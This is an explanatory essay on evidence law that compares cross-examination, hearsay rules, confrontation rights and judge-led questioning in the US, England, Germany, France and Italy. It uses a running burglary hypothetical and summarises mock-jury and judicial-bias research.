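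Recording may also affect jurors' judgment. Thomas argues that people feel less empathy for someone on a screen and find that person's credibility harder to assess. In the mock-trial studies that Seaton and colleagues summarise, video links and recordings influenced individual jurors in different directions but did not change outcomes overall. Those studies did not measure whether jurors could tell accurate witnesses from inaccurate ones. Seeing less of a witness's demeanour might not matter much, given how often confidence misleads jurors. The early police interview could also help jurors, as it did in Reardon and Fisher's experiment, provided the officer questioned the witness well.

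### Defence objections and legal limits

The strongest practical objection to recording early is that the defence may not yet have all the evidence. Suppose the police hand over a photograph showing that a delivery van blocked Sam's view of the bakery, but only after the lawyers have cross-examined him. The court can recall Sam, but the recording was supposed to spare him further questioning. Or it can show the jury the photograph without asking him about it, which is unfair to Sam if he had moved to another window. Melly said she had very occasionally had to discuss recalling a witness.

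During the pilot, prosecutors tried to disclose everything before charging the defendant. Melly told the committee that the number of cases had since grown and that disclosure now often continued after the first hearings. Barristers also sometimes leave one trial for an hour to conduct a recorded cross-examination in another case that may involve thousands of pages of documents. This makes it hard to prepare the kind of questioning that exposed Pigott.

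Defence lawyers also object to submitting their questions in advance. Seaton and colleagues report that some people interviewed about the pilot thought the rules made it harder for the defence to react to new information. A good follow-up question depends on the answer before it, so no list can include every one. The defence may also lose the element of surprise, because the prosecutor can see where the questions are leading. Surprise matters most when a witness may be lying and the lawyer has evidence to confront him with, and much less when the questions are about, for example, whether a nine-year-old could see across a dark street.

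Before English judges grant a special measure, the 1999 Act requires them to consider whether the measure would improve the witness's evidence and whether it might prevent the other side from testing that evidence effectively.

American judges must also respect the defendant's constitutional right to confront witnesses. In *Maryland v. Craig* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court approved a procedure in which children testified by one-way video against Sandra Craig, who ran their preschool. The children sat in a separate room with both lawyers and could not see Craig, while she, the judge and the jury watched on a screen. The Court allowed this because the children still took an oath, faced full cross-examination and testified in view of the jury.

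But the trial judge must first find that the particular child needs the protection. The child's distress must come from the defendant's presence, not just from being in court, and must be more than ordinary nervousness. Four justices dissented, arguing that the Constitution guarantees a face-to-face meeting. In *Pitts v. Mississippi* (2025), the Court confirmed that the judge must make this finding even when state law entitles child witnesses to a screen.

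In England, the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, has recommended that complainants in sexual offence cases be entitled to standard protective measures without having to ask a judge. Hartley, Hohl and Newlove all supported this at a 2025 hearing, but Alex Davies-Jones, the victims minister, preferred to leave the decision to judges for the time being.

According to the Criminal Bar Association's *The Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026), clauses 8 to 16 of the government's bill would widen the range of special measures and further restrict inappropriate cross-examination in sexual assault cases. Clause 15 deals with recorded cross-examination. In Parallel Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill (Tenth sitting)*, a minister explains that under clause 9 a lawyer would need the judge's permission to bring up a complainant's claim for compensation. The judge could allow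 it only if it had "substantial probative value" on an important issue. This would keep out unfair insinuation, but the judge would have to decide, before the jury hears the evidence, whether a possible motive to lie is worth exploring.

The bill was not yet law on 4 October 2026, when the justice secretary announced changes to it (Ministry of Justice, *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster*, 2026). The government also abandoned its plans for trials without juries that month (Scottish Legal News, *Westminster's Justice Committee welcomes defeat of juryless trials*).

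## Excluding statements that were never cross-examined

A recorded cross-examination at least lets Daniel's lawyer question Sam, but sometimes nobody can question the person who saw the crime. Suppose Ruth has moved abroad and will not return for the trial, so the prosecutor calls her neighbour Helen instead. Helen testifies, "Ruth told me she saw Daniel break the window."

This is hearsay because Ruth spoke outside the trial and the prosecutor wants the jury to believe what she said. Common-law courts traditionally exclude hearsay unless an exception applies. If the prosecutor only wanted to explain why Helen phoned the police, the same words would not be hearsay, since they would explain the call even if Ruth was wrong.

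### What the lawyer can no longer ask

Daniel's lawyer can still question Helen about whether she misheard Ruth or is lying about the conversation, but cannot question Ruth about her own perception, memory, sincerity or choice of words. *Testing Tribe's Triangle* (Sevier, 2015) describes hearsay as having two sets of possible faults, one for each speaker, and says cross-examination can test for only one set.

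Some of these losses are worse than others. If Ruth actually said that Daniel "was at the window", one question to her would clear up the misunderstanding, but Helen can only repeat what she thought Ruth meant. Helen may know that the street lamp was out, but she probably doesn't know how long Ruth was looking. If Ruth was lying, the lawyer cannot get her to swear that she spent the evening at home and then confront her with the car-park receipt. The loss may be smaller for memory, because if Ruth spoke to Helen on the night of the burglary, her remark may be more accurate than anything she could say in court months later.

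### Why there are so many exceptions

The American federal rules contain nearly thirty exceptions to the rule against hearsay. Some cover statements that the drafters thought reliable, such as business records and "excited utterances", which are statements made while the speaker is still agitated by an event. Others apply only when the speaker is unavailable, and cover some earlier testimony and some statements by dying people. The drafters conceded that this second kind of hearsay is not as good as live testimony, but preferred it to "complete loss of the evidence".

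A reliability exception usually deals with one or two of the four failings and leaves the others. If Ruth shouted "Daniel's breaking the window!" as it happened, she had no time to forget and little time to invent, but she could still have mistaken a stranger for Daniel in the dark. Sevier (2023), in *Evidence-Based Hearsay*, doubts that speaking immediately prevents invention, citing research in which people produced lies very quickly. He also points out that dying people often have impaired memory and speech. But he warns that few studies bear directly on the exceptions, and that those on stress and identification disagree.

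England has gone further in admitting such statements. Under the Criminal Justice Act 2003, a court can admit a statement from an identified witness who is dead, is too ill to testify, cannot be found, or is abroad when it is not reasonably practicable to bring them to court. With the judge's permission, it can also admit a statement from a witness too frightened to testify. An English jury might therefore hear Ruth's signed police statement without seeing her.

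### The American confrontation right

The U.S. Constitution gives a criminal defendant the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him". This right is separate from the hearsay rule, which applies in civil and criminal cases and restricts both sides. The confrontation right restricts only the prosecution. Hearsay that a prosecutor offers against a defendant has to satisfy both the hearsay rule and the confrontation right.

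For a time, the hearsay rule and the Confrontation Clause excluded nearly the same statements. In *Ohio v. Roberts* (1980), the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use an absent witness's statement if it fell within a well-established hearsay exception or otherwise seemed reliable. The Court abandoned that approach in *Crawford v. Washington* (2004). Michael Crawford had stabbed a man he accused of trying to rape his wife. A state rule on marital privilege kept her from testifying, so prosecutors played her recorded police interview, which undercut his claim of self-defence. The Washington courts had disagreed about whether her statement was reliable.

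The Supreme Court reversed the conviction and held that the Constitution requires reliability to be tested by cross-examination. Justice Antonin Scalia compared admitting an untested statement because it is obviously reliable to denying a jury trial because the defendant is obviously guilty. Under *Crawford*, prosecutors can use an absent witness's "testimonial" statement only if the witness is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance to cross-examine her.

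*Crawford* did not fully define "testimonial". In *Davis v. Washington* (2006), the Court looked to the primary purpose of the questioning. A woman had told an emergency operator that a man was beating her, and her words were not testimonial because she was seeking help. In a companion case, a woman described an assault to police after the danger had passed. Her statement was testimonial because its main purpose was to establish past events for a possible prosecution.

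*Michigan v. Bryant* (2011) broadened the idea of an emergency. Police found a man with a fatal gunshot wound at a petrol station, and he told them who had shot him. The shooting had happened about 25 minutes earlier and several streets away, but the majority thought the officers were mainly dealing with an armed man still at large. The majority also said that the ordinary hearsay rules about reliability were relevant to the decision. Scalia objected that this brought back the approach *Crawford* had rejected.

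In an American court, Ruth's signed police statement would be testimonial. An emergency call made while the burglar was still in the bakery probably would not be, and neither would her remark to Helen over the garden fence. The Constitution would therefore exclude the statement that an officer wrote down and Ruth checked, while only the hearsay rule would apply to the gossip. This is a poor way to sort reliable statements from unreliable ones, but it makes more sense as a limit on the state's power to build a case from interviews with people the defendant never gets to question, as the Crown did against Raleigh.

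### Laboratory reports and the current test

Forensic reports are also testimonial if analysts write them mainly for use in court. In 2009 the Court held that a defendant had the right to cross-examine the analysts who had certified that a powder was cocaine. In another case in 2011, it refused to let a colleague testify in place of the analyst who had done the test.

In the Supreme Court case *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), Arizona tried to avoid these decisions. The analyst Elizabeth Rast had tested substances that police seized from Jason Smith but left the laboratory before his trial. Another analyst, Greggory Longoni, read her records and gave what the state called his "independent opinion" that the substances were methamphetamine, marijuana and cannabis. Arizona's courts reasoned that Rast's statements only explained the basis for Longoni's opinion, so the prosecution was not offering them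 as true.

The Supreme Court rejected this, because Longoni's opinion was worthless unless Rast had carried out the tests she described. Longoni could not act as Rast's "mouthpiece", but he could still testify about the laboratory's usual procedures, or answer a hypothetical question if the state separately proved the facts assumed in the question.

The Supreme Court did not decide whether Rast's notes were testimonial. It suggested that some laboratory records might not be, such as those an analyst wrote mainly for quality control or as personal reminders. Justice Clarence Thomas would ask whether a statement was formal and solemn, like an affidavit, rather than why it was made. Justice Neil Gorsuch questioned whether the primary-purpose test was correct and asked whose purpose should count. In March 2025, when the Court declined to hear *Franklin v. New York*, Gorsuch repeated his doubts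 and Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the Court should reconsider *Crawford* in a suitable case.

### Witnesses who appear but cannot remember

A defendant's confrontation right can be satisfied even when the witness cannot remember the basis for an earlier statement. In *United States v. Owens* (1988), a severe beating had impaired the memory of John Foster, a prison guard. He could not identify his attacker when an FBI agent first tried to interview him in hospital, but at a later interview he named Owens and picked out his photograph. At trial Foster remembered making this identification, but he could not remember seeing his attacker or say whether anyone had suggested Owens's name to him. The Supreme Court nevertheless held that Owens had been able to cross-examine him.

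Foster could at least describe what he had been doing before the attack and how the blows felt, but lower courts have accepted witnesses who could say much less. *False Accuracy in Criminal Trials* describes *State v. White*, a Louisiana murder case in which the main evidence was a witness's videotaped police interview. An unrelated accident then destroyed the witness's memory of the shooting, the interview and the accident itself. He could tell the jury his age and address and that he recognised himself on the tape, but little else. The appeal court upheld White's conviction, reasoning that the Constitution does not require cross-examination to be "meaningful or effective".

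The jurors could watch the man's face, but they could not tell from his manner while giving his address whether he had seen White shoot anyone. White's lawyer could point out the memory loss, which might make jurors more cautious, but could not ask how far away the witness had been or whether the police had suggested a name. The cross-examination therefore hardly tested his accusation. *Owens* may matter more now that federal juries can treat a testifying witness's contradictory earlier statements as proof, because that change also depends on lawyers being able to cross-examine the witness.

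### The European balancing test

The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights, considers whether the trial as a whole was fair. The Convention entitles a defendant to "examine or have examined" the witnesses against him. In 2009 a chamber of seven judges ruled against the United Kingdom in two cases because the convictions rested solely or decisively on statements from people the defence had never questioned. The British courts resisted this rule, and the European court's larger Grand Chamber relaxed it in *Al-Khawaja and Tahery v. United Kingdom* (2011).

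Imad Al-Khawaja was a doctor accused of indecently assaulting two patients under hypnosis. One died before the trial, and the prosecution read her police statement to the jury. The Grand Chamber accepted that the statement was decisive on the charge involving her but found the trial fair. Two friends had testified about what she told them soon after the alleged assault, and the other patient, whom the defence could cross-examine, gave a strikingly similar account.

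Ali Tahery was accused of a stabbing. The only witness who said he had seen Tahery do it was too frightened to testify, so the jury heard his statement. The judge warned the jurors about relying on it, but the Grand Chamber found the trial unfair because no other evidence supported the statement strongly enough.

Under the test that emerged from these cases, courts consider whether there was a good reason for the witness's absence, whether the statement was the sole or decisive evidence, and whether there were enough safeguards to make up for the lack of questioning. In *Schatschaschwili v. Germany* (2015), the Grand Chamber explained that the lack of a good reason for the absence does not automatically make a trial unfair, and that a trial may need safeguards even when the statement is important but not the sole or decisive evidence.

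That case concerned a robbery of two Latvian women in Göttingen. An investigating judge interviewed them before they went home, but nobody told the suspect or appointed a lawyer who could attend. The women later refused to testify, saying the crime had traumatised them. The German trial court treated their statements cautiously and had some supporting evidence. The Grand Chamber still found a violation by nine votes to eight, largely because the authorities had given up a foreseeable chance to let the defence question the women.

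*Crawford* would normally have kept all these police statements out. The European test lets a court use a dead woman's account when other evidence supports it, which seems better for finding the truth. But careful judges can reach opposite answers on the same facts, as the vote in *Schatschaschwili* shows. A judge who decides that other evidence makes up for the lack of cross-examination must also guess what the witness would have said under it.

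### Whether jurors trust hearsay too much

A common justification for the hearsay rule in American law is the assumption that jurors give hearsay more weight than it deserves. Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos tested this in 1991 by giving mock jurors versions of a trial transcript that varied in the strength of the hearsay and of the other evidence. Participants rated strong or moderate hearsay as more important to their decisions than weak hearsay, but they were no more likely to convict with strong hearsay than with none.

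In *Juror Decision Making and the Evaluation of Hearsay Evidence*, Miene, Park and Borgida (1992) used four versions of a videotaped trial, which gave mock jurors circumstantial evidence alone or with hearsay, an eyewitness, or both. The hearsay witness and the eyewitness reported virtually the same facts, but jurors convicted less often after the hearsay than after the eyewitness testimony. Adding hearsay to the circumstantial evidence made no significant difference to convictions, and Miene and colleagues concluded that jurors, if anything, gave hearsay too little weight.

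Neither study had a real event to check the verdicts against. Kovera, Park and Penrod (1992), in *Jurors' Perceptions of Eyewitness and Hearsay Evidence*, came closer by showing three people a film scene of a lawyer meeting a client. These eyewitnesses described the scene one day, two days or a week later, and correctly recalled 30, 20 and 11 details respectively. Six other people, the hearsay witnesses, watched recordings of these accounts and repeated them, recalling an average of 13 details after a day and fewer than 5 after a week. Then 162 students judged a misconduct case against the lawyer. They all watched an eyewitness, and most also watched a hearsay witness.

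The students rated eyewitnesses as more accurate than hearsay witnesses (5.36 against 4.19). They did not notice that some eyewitnesses were more accurate than others, but they rated hearsay witnesses who had waited a day as more accurate than those who had waited a week (4.69 against 3.54). Kovera and colleagues concluded that people may be better at judging hearsay than eyewitness testimony.

The students' detailed ratings suggest a less flattering explanation. The two hearsay witnesses who had listened to the worst eyewitness received average quality ratings of 5.13 and 4.38, while the two who had listened to the best received 4.76 and 2.69. Each condition had only one person, so these differences may just reflect who spoke well. Still, the students seem to have noticed when a witness had little to repeat, but not when the original account was poor. The hearsay rule exists mainly because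 of faults in the original account.

Sevier tested the effect of those faults in a 2015 experiment. He gave 687 people a written trial about stolen CDs, in which a bystander repeated the store manager's accusation. Depending on the version, the bystander's answers revealed a fault in the manager's account (for instance, that he had left his glasses on the counter), a fault in the bystander's own, both or neither. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the defendant's likelihood of guilt at 4.45 with no fault, 3.88 with only the manager's, 3.64 with only the bystander's and 3.13 with both. The difference between 3.88 and 3.64 was not statistically significant, so people seemed to give the absent speaker's faults as much weight as those of the witness in court.

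The jurors could allow for the manager's poor eyesight because somebody had told them about his glasses. If he were absent and the bystander had not noticed the glasses, no juror could do so. The experiment therefore shows that people allow sensibly for a fault they know about, but it does not show how they cope with faults that only cross-examination would reveal.

In 2023 Sevier reported further experiments, including one about a theft from a convenience store. The defence did nothing to expose faults in the eyewitness's account. Jurors rated the evidence at 4.09 when the eyewitness testified, 3.23 when the account came through one other person, 2.88 through two and 2.15 through three. Sevier recruited 200 people but kept only the 156 who passed checks on attention and comprehension. Courts don't screen jurors this way, so real juries may include people who lose track of who told what to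 whom.

Cases of alleged child abuse fit the pattern less well. In research that Sevier reviews, mock jurors were more likely to convict when a child testified than when her mother repeated the allegation. But in *The believability of hearsay testimony in a child sexual assault trial*, people who read a trial summary found an adult's report of a girl's allegation quite believable. The report raised their belief in the defendant's guilt about as much as the girl's own testimony did. Jurors may doubt a young child's ability to testify and trust an adult who describes the same events fluently.

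That fluency can hide a serious error, because an interviewer may remember a child volunteering an allegation that the interviewer had actually suggested. Mock jurors have given less weight to hearsay from children when they knew about suggestive questioning, but jurors cannot allow for questions that the interviewer has forgotten asking. A recording of the interview would reveal those questions.

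Overall, the experiments contradict the idea that jurors treat hearsay like live testimony, but they do not establish that jurors discount it by the right amount. Many jurors trust eyewitnesses too readily, so they could give hearsay less weight than live testimony and still give it too much.

### Making parties produce the better witness

Courts might have good reason to exclude hearsay even if jurors judged it perfectly, because exclusion gives parties a reason to bring the original witness. If Helen can tell the jury what Ruth saw, the prosecutor has less reason to pay for Ruth's flight or expose her to Daniel's lawyer. The legal scholar Dale Nance argued similarly in *The Best Evidence Principle* (1988) that exclusion makes parties present the best evidence reasonably available. At Raleigh's trial, his accuser, Lord Cobham, was imprisoned nearby. The Crown refused to produce him partly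 because he might "for favour or fear" take back what he had said.

A discount by jurors reduces the temptation to hide a witness but does not remove it. As an invented example, suppose that an eyewitness who holds up under cross-examination persuades the jury 80% of the time, one who breaks down persuades it 30% of the time, and hearsay persuades it 50% of the time. If *p* is the chance that she breaks down, calling her will succeed with probability

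0.8(1 − *p*) + 0.3*p* = 0.8 − 0.5*p*

The prosecutor does better with hearsay whenever *p* is above 0.6. If jurors discounted hearsay more heavily, so that it succeeded only 40% of the time, the threshold would rise to 0.8. In both cases, the prosecutor would use hearsay in place of live testimony from the witnesses most likely to break down.

Jurors could counter this by treating an unexplained absence as a warning. *Omission Suspicion* (Sevier, 2012) reports six experiments in which mock jurors paid attention to why a party had chosen hearsay. In a 2023 follow-up, 118 people rated an eyewitness's evidence at 5.51 when he testified, 4.69 when he had died and an emergency operator repeated his call, and 3.83 when the prosecutor was shielding him from cross-examination. But the participants learned the prosecutor's motive from the trial materials. A real prosecutor is unlikely to reveal such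 a motive, so jurors may not know when to be suspicious.

People also object to hearsay because it seems unfair. Sevier gave 122 people a case modelled on Raleigh's, and 90.2% were dissatisfied with the trial when the accuser's confession replaced his testimony, compared with 52.5% when he testified. Most of those who disliked the hearsay version blamed unfairness to the defendant more than the risk of error. Kovera and colleagues found no such drop in satisfaction when the hearsay witness had a good memory, but their jurors always saw a live eyewitness as well. Sevier would exclude only hearsay that accuses someone of wrongdoing, though he leaves open whether to make an exception for statements by people who have since died.

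The main difficulty for the argument about incentives is that some witnesses are dead. Excluding their statements cannot make them testify, as with Al-Khawaja's patient, and it deprives jurors of evidence they would have discounted sensibly. Exclusion can even benefit a defendant who caused the witness's absence. American courts therefore admit a statement if the defendant caused the absence in order to prevent testimony, but in *Giles v. California* (2008) the Supreme Court held that this exception does not apply when the defendant killed the witness for some other reason.

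Even when a witness will be unavailable at trial, exclusion can encourage the authorities to have the witness cross-examined earlier. If the police know that Ruth is about to emigrate, they can arrange for Daniel's lawyer to question her on video before she goes. The German authorities failed to do roughly this in Göttingen. The incentive does not help when a witness dies unexpectedly or the police have not yet identified a suspect.

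## Judge-led questioning and the investigation file

In a common-law trial, a prosecutor who wants to use Ruth's account must normally let Daniel's lawyer question her. In a German trial, a judge asks most of the questions and has usually already read her police statement in the official investigation file, or dossier. The dossier helps the judge ask informed questions, but it may also lead the judge to a conclusion too early.

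### Ruth's testimony in a German court

Suppose the bakery is in Germany, and that when the baker came downstairs during the break-in, the burglar knocked him unconscious with a crowbar. The crime is serious enough for a regional court, where two or three professional judges and two lay judges decide together on guilt and sentence.

Ruth first tells the police what she saw. An officer typically summarises her answers and she signs the summary. The prosecutor, who directs the investigation, may interview her too. German prosecutors must by law look for evidence in a suspect's favour as well as against him, so somebody should ask Ruth about the street lamp and the quarrel over the fence even if Daniel has no lawyer yet. The records go into the dossier, which Daniel's lawyer can read when the investigation ends, if not earlier.

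The prosecutor then sends the indictment and the dossier to the court. Its professional judges decide whether a conviction is likely enough to justify a trial. If it is, the same judges normally conduct the trial. The presiding judge uses the dossier to plan which witnesses to summon and in what order.

Daniel may speak first at the trial, while Ruth waits outside. When her turn comes, the *German Code of Criminal Procedure* (2024) requires the presiding judge to let her, like any witness, give a connected account of what she knows before asking specific questions. The judge then asks questions to fill any gaps and may confront her with her police statement: "You told the officer that the man wore a cap. Do you remember that?" The written statement normally cannot replace her testimony. The other judges, the prosecutor, Daniel's lawyer and Daniel himself may question her afterwards. If she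 were under 18, the presiding judge would normally put everyone's questions to her.

The judges must base their verdict on the trial, not the investigation file, and explain in writing why they believed or disbelieved Ruth. *Im falschen Film*, a German article on judicial error, warns that the judge who drafts this explanation often relies on personal notes that are several months old.

In France, an investigating judge compiles the dossier in the most serious cases. Witnesses there also speak without interruption before the presiding judge questions them. Stephen's comparison with fighting by proxy became less apt in 2000, when a reform let defence lawyers question witnesses directly once the presiding judge gives them the floor. A murder case still goes to a court with jurors, who have not read the dossier and normally deliberate without it. Since 2023, an armed robbery like the one at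 the bakery has usually gone to five professional judges, who can consult the whole dossier while deliberating.

### What the lawyers can do

German law provides for cross-examination. The 1949 edition of the code, the *Strafprozessordnung*, contains a rule, still in force, that the presiding judge must let the prosecutor and the defence question the witnesses they have named if both ask to do so. The side that named a witness goes first. Lawyers hardly ever ask. Daniel's lawyer would need the prosecutor's agreement, and the judge could still put further questions afterwards. It may also seem unwise to take the questioning away from the judge, who will help decide the case.

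Daniel's lawyer does not need anyone's agreement, though, to question Ruth after the judges have finished. The presiding judge may reject irrelevant or unsuitable questions, but the lawyer can ask the full court to overrule that decision. The lawyer can also apply for the court to hear more evidence, such as testimony from a car-park attendant, and the court may refuse the application only on grounds listed in the code.

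The lawyer mainly loses control over the order of questions. If the dossier contains the car-park receipt, the judge may ask Ruth about it before she has committed to a story. The judge can hold the receipt back, as a cross-examiner would, but a judge who already believes Ruth has less reason to do so than a lawyer whose client may go to prison.

### The case for a single questioner

An uninterrupted account lets Ruth say what she remembers, including any doubts, before anyone suggests an answer. Free accounts tend to contain fewer errors than answers to pointed questions, but they also leave more out. A judge also has no client to protect by confusing her or insisting on one-word answers. Judges can still phrase questions badly, though, and a nervous witness may find it harder to contradict a judge than a lawyer.

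John Langbein made the best-known American argument for judge-led questioning in *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* (1985). He thought that American lawyers damage testimony by coaching their own witnesses and distorting what the other side's witnesses say. German lawyers generally avoid discussing testimony with witnesses before trial, because judges may distrust witnesses who have done so. Langbein was writing about civil cases, in which the parties' lawyers still choose the issues and propose the witnesses. His argument about coaching applies to criminal trials too, but there even a neutral judge works from a dossier that is not neutral, because police and prosecutors compiled it.

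Mirjan Damaška, a comparative lawyer at Yale, explained why the dossier and the active judge tend to go together. *The Faces of Justice and State Authority* (1986) contrasts courts run by a hierarchy of career officials with courts that give power to loosely connected equals, including amateurs such as jurors. A hierarchy needs written records because one official passes the case to the next and superiors review the result, while jurors who hear everything in one continuous trial can decide a case without them.

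Damaška also distinguished procedures by their purpose. If a trial exists to settle a dispute, the parties can decide what to contest and the judge can remain passive. If it exists to carry out state policy, such as punishing the guilty, a judge who ignores an obvious question because neither side asked it is failing at the job. These are ideal types, and real courts mix them. The distinction still gives reason to doubt that a country can add cross-examination to its existing procedure and have it work as it does in England. A judge without a dossier may not know what to ask, and a lawyer who has always relied on the judge may not be ready to take over the questioning.

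### How reading the dossier might mislead a judge

The main worry is that a judge who has read the investigation file will use the trial to confirm it. Suppose the file leads the judge to expect that Helen, the neighbour, will support Ruth, but Helen testifies that Daniel was at her house. The judge can decide that Helen is unreliable, decide that the other witnesses are enough without her, or doubt Daniel's guilt. Doubting his guilt means reconsidering everything that seemed to fit together, so doubting Helen is easier.

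This explanation comes from the theory of cognitive dissonance, which the psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957. People find conflicting beliefs uncomfortable and look for ways to remove the conflict. Bernd Schünemann, a German professor of criminal law, therefore predicted that judges would give too much weight to evidence that fits the dossier and too little to evidence that does not, which he called the perseverance effect. In *Cuestiones básicas de la estructura y reforma del procedimiento penal*, Schünemann adds an alignment effect, in which the judge is drawn towards the prosecutor's conclusions. He points out that police build the dossier around their suspicions, so it gives a selective picture of the crime from the start.

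A judge could also go wrong just by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the judge starts with even odds on Daniel's guilt, and Ruth's account is four times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. The odds of guilt become 4 to 1, or 80%. If the judge reads that account in the dossier and then treats it as new evidence when Ruth repeats it in court, the odds become 16 to 1, or 94%. Suppose Helen then gives testimony that is four times as likely if Daniel is innocent as if he is guilty. The probability of guilt should return to 50%, but a judge who counted Ruth's account twice would still put it at 80%.

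### Schünemann's experiments

Schünemann and his colleagues at the University of Mannheim tested these predictions in simulated trials. Barton's (1993) lecture to defence lawyers, *Der Zeitpunkt des Beweisantrages unter Berücksichtigung des Inertia-Effektes*, describes three of the experiments.

In one study, 45 participants acted as judges. Some read an incriminating file and others an ambiguous one, and all decided whether to open a trial. They then all read the same trial record, which the researchers had designed to leave guilt uncertain. Those who had read the incriminating file convicted more often and were more confident in their decisions.

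In another experiment, 34 trainee lawyers read the same investigation file and almost the same trial record. For some, the record ended with a surprise defence witness who accused the prosecution witnesses of lying as part of a plot against the defendant. Of the trainees who read this testimony, 80% convicted, compared with 68% of those who did not. Those who read it also rated the main prosecution witnesses as more credible. With so few participants, the gap in convictions amounts to about two people, so it could easily be due to chance. The difference in credibility ratings was statistically significant and is better evidence that the surprise testimony backfired.

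The third experiment used 35 judges and prosecutors, who followed a trial on a computer. Some had received the full investigation file several days earlier. A defence witness again appeared near the end. Those who knew the file convicted significantly more often, remembered this witness's testimony less well, and attributed statements to him that he had never made.

*A Teoria da Dissonância Cognitiva e a Imparcialidade do Juiz* (Cabral and Araújo, 2023) summarises what seems to be the same computer experiment or a larger version of it. Every judge who knew the file convicted, while those who did not know it reached mixed verdicts. Participants who could question witnesses paid more attention to the testimony. Those who knew the file asked the most questions but remembered less of the witnesses' answers, getting about 60% right on a memory test, compared with about 70% for the others.

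Schünemann concluded that judges use their questions to confirm their first hypothesis, according to a passage quoted in *O juiz penal e a teoria da dissonância cognitiva*. The number of questions does not show this, because someone who has read a file has more to ask about. Researchers would have to compare the content of the questions, for instance by counting how many could have produced an answer that helped the defendant.

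The poorer memory for defence evidence is more worrying than the higher conviction rate. The simulated case had no known right answer, so the judges who convicted may have been correct, and the extra information in the file might have helped them. But forgetting or inventing what a witness said cannot help a judge reach the right verdict.

### How far the results apply

Barton accepts the basic finding but limits it to ambiguous cases with unreliable evidence. The witnesses in two of the experiments were prison inmates, and the defence witness was dubious. A judge's expectations would probably have less influence if the evidence were a fingerprint or a reliable document. Barton also notes that the lay judges and some of the professional judges on a panel have usually not read the file. They can resist a colleague who has, although that colleague may be the one who questions Ruth and chooses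 which inconsistencies to pursue.

The presiding judge can also influence the other judges through the order of the evidence. Barton describes a robbery trial in which two young men had locked an elderly couple in a cellar, where they suffered for days because the rescue the robbers had expected did not come. The presiding judge had the husband testify immediately after the prosecutor read the charge. Both lay judges were pensioners. The defendants gave their account only days later, and the court sentenced them to almost ten years. Barton thinks they waited too long, but nobody can know whether a different order would have shortened the sentence.

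He therefore advises German defence lawyers to present favourable evidence early, preferably before the trial. Wellman gave the opposite advice for catching a liar. Barton makes an exception for documents and forensic evidence that can conclusively refute a witness who has first committed to a story. So Daniel's lawyer could still hold back the car-park receipt, but should probably not hold back Helen.

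Another objection is that Schünemann's results may not apply outside Germany. Brazilian reformers used them to argue that the judge who supervises an investigation should not conduct the trial. Pereira (2020) replies that German judges dominate the gathering of evidence at trial much more than Brazilian judges do. He also stresses, following European Court decisions, that a judge who approves a search or detention applies a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and so can later acquit without contradicting that decision. This is a good reason not to presume bias in every such case, but the Mannheim participants could also have acquitted without contradicting themselves, and those who knew the file acquitted less often.

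More recent evidence supports part of Schünemann's concern. Rassin had 105 Dutch criminal judges study one of two versions of a case file, which differed only in details that proved nothing about guilt. Those details still influenced how convinced the judges were and whether they preferred further inquiries likely to confirm guilt. Every judge read a file, so the experiment did not test whether judges would do better without one, or whether live testimony could correct the first impression.

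Schünemann and Bandilla (1989), in *Perseverance in Courtroom Decisions*, concluded that the best arrangement is an active judge with no previous knowledge of the case, which neither Germany nor the United States has. Such a judge would be attentive because of asking the questions and would not be influenced by the dossier, but it is hard to see how they could question anyone well in a fraud case with thousands of documents. Alternatively, one judge could read the dossier and ask the questions while others who had not read it decided the verdict. A French murder trial comes close to this, since the presiding judge has read the dossier and the jurors have not, but the presiding judge also deliberates and votes with them.

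### When a confession replaces the questioning

The trial can correct the investigation file only if it takes place. In *Land Without Plea Bargaining* (1979), Langbein argued that German judges could try serious cases quickly enough not to need the deals that settle most American prosecutions. But when Schünemann surveyed judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers in the 1980s, they reported informal agreements in 25 to 35% of criminal cases. He later estimated that courts made or attempted such agreements in at least half of cases. The defendant typically confesses in return for a lighter sentence, and the court hears much less evidence.

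Schünemann objects that the confession then merely endorses the dossier, so no witness can challenge it. If Daniel confesses to get a shorter sentence, Ruth never has to explain how well she could see. Germany gave these agreements a legal basis in 2009 and still requires judges to establish the truth, but a judge who checks a brief confession against the dossier does not independently test the police account.

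### Italy's attempt to keep the file from the judge

Italy tried to deal with the dossier directly. Illuminati explains in *The Frustrated Turn to Adversarial Procedure in Italy* that the country's older system followed the French code of 1808. An investigating judge gathered evidence before trial. According to Orlandi (2019), these findings heavily influenced the verdict, even though the trial was formally oral and public.

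The code adopted in 1988 split the dossier in two. The prosecutor keeps a file with the witnesses' statements to the police, and the trial judge receives a much thinner one, mainly the charge and records of steps that can't be repeated, such as a search. If Ruth testified in Italy, the prosecutor would question her first, but could not ask leading questions because the prosecution had called her. Daniel's lawyer would then cross-examine her. The judge could ask further questions afterwards and order more evidence if absolutely necessary. Orlandi warns against calling this a copy of the common-law system. Professional judges still take part in every verdict and give written reasons.

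The hardest question was what to do when a witness changed her story. Suppose Ruth names Daniel to the police but says at trial that she saw nobody. Under the original code, the prosecutor could generally use her first statement only to attack her credibility, not to prove that Daniel was there. This protected Daniel from an accusation made in a police station, but it gave criminals a reason to frighten witnesses before the trial.

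In 1992, a year of Mafia bombings, Italy's Constitutional Court struck down this limit, reasoning that a criminal trial exists to find the truth and that relevant evidence should not be discarded without good reason. The Court also made it easier to use statements by accomplices who had accused a defendant and then refused to answer questions in court. Parliament restricted the use of these statements again in 1997, and the Court loosened the restriction the following year. *Adversary System Experiment in Continental Europe* cites organised crime, the duty to prosecute every case and the old ideal of material truth as the causes of the Court's resistance.

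Parliament responded in 1999 by amending Article 111 of the Constitution. The amended article, reproduced in Canestrini Lex's *Italian criminal procedure code*, requires trials to be adversarial, with the parties on equal terms before an impartial judge. It also forbids courts to convict on the statements of someone who has always freely chosen to avoid questioning by the defence. It allows exceptions to adversarial testing if the defendant consents, questioning is genuinely impossible, or someone has unlawfully interfered with the witness.

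A 2001 law then restored the general rule that a witness's earlier contradictory statement can be used only to challenge her credibility, unless she has been threatened or bribed. Italian judges are therefore more restricted than American federal jurors, who may now treat such a statement as proof. An Italian judge who suspects that Ruth told the police the truth may have to acquit Daniel unless there is evidence that someone threatened or bribed her.

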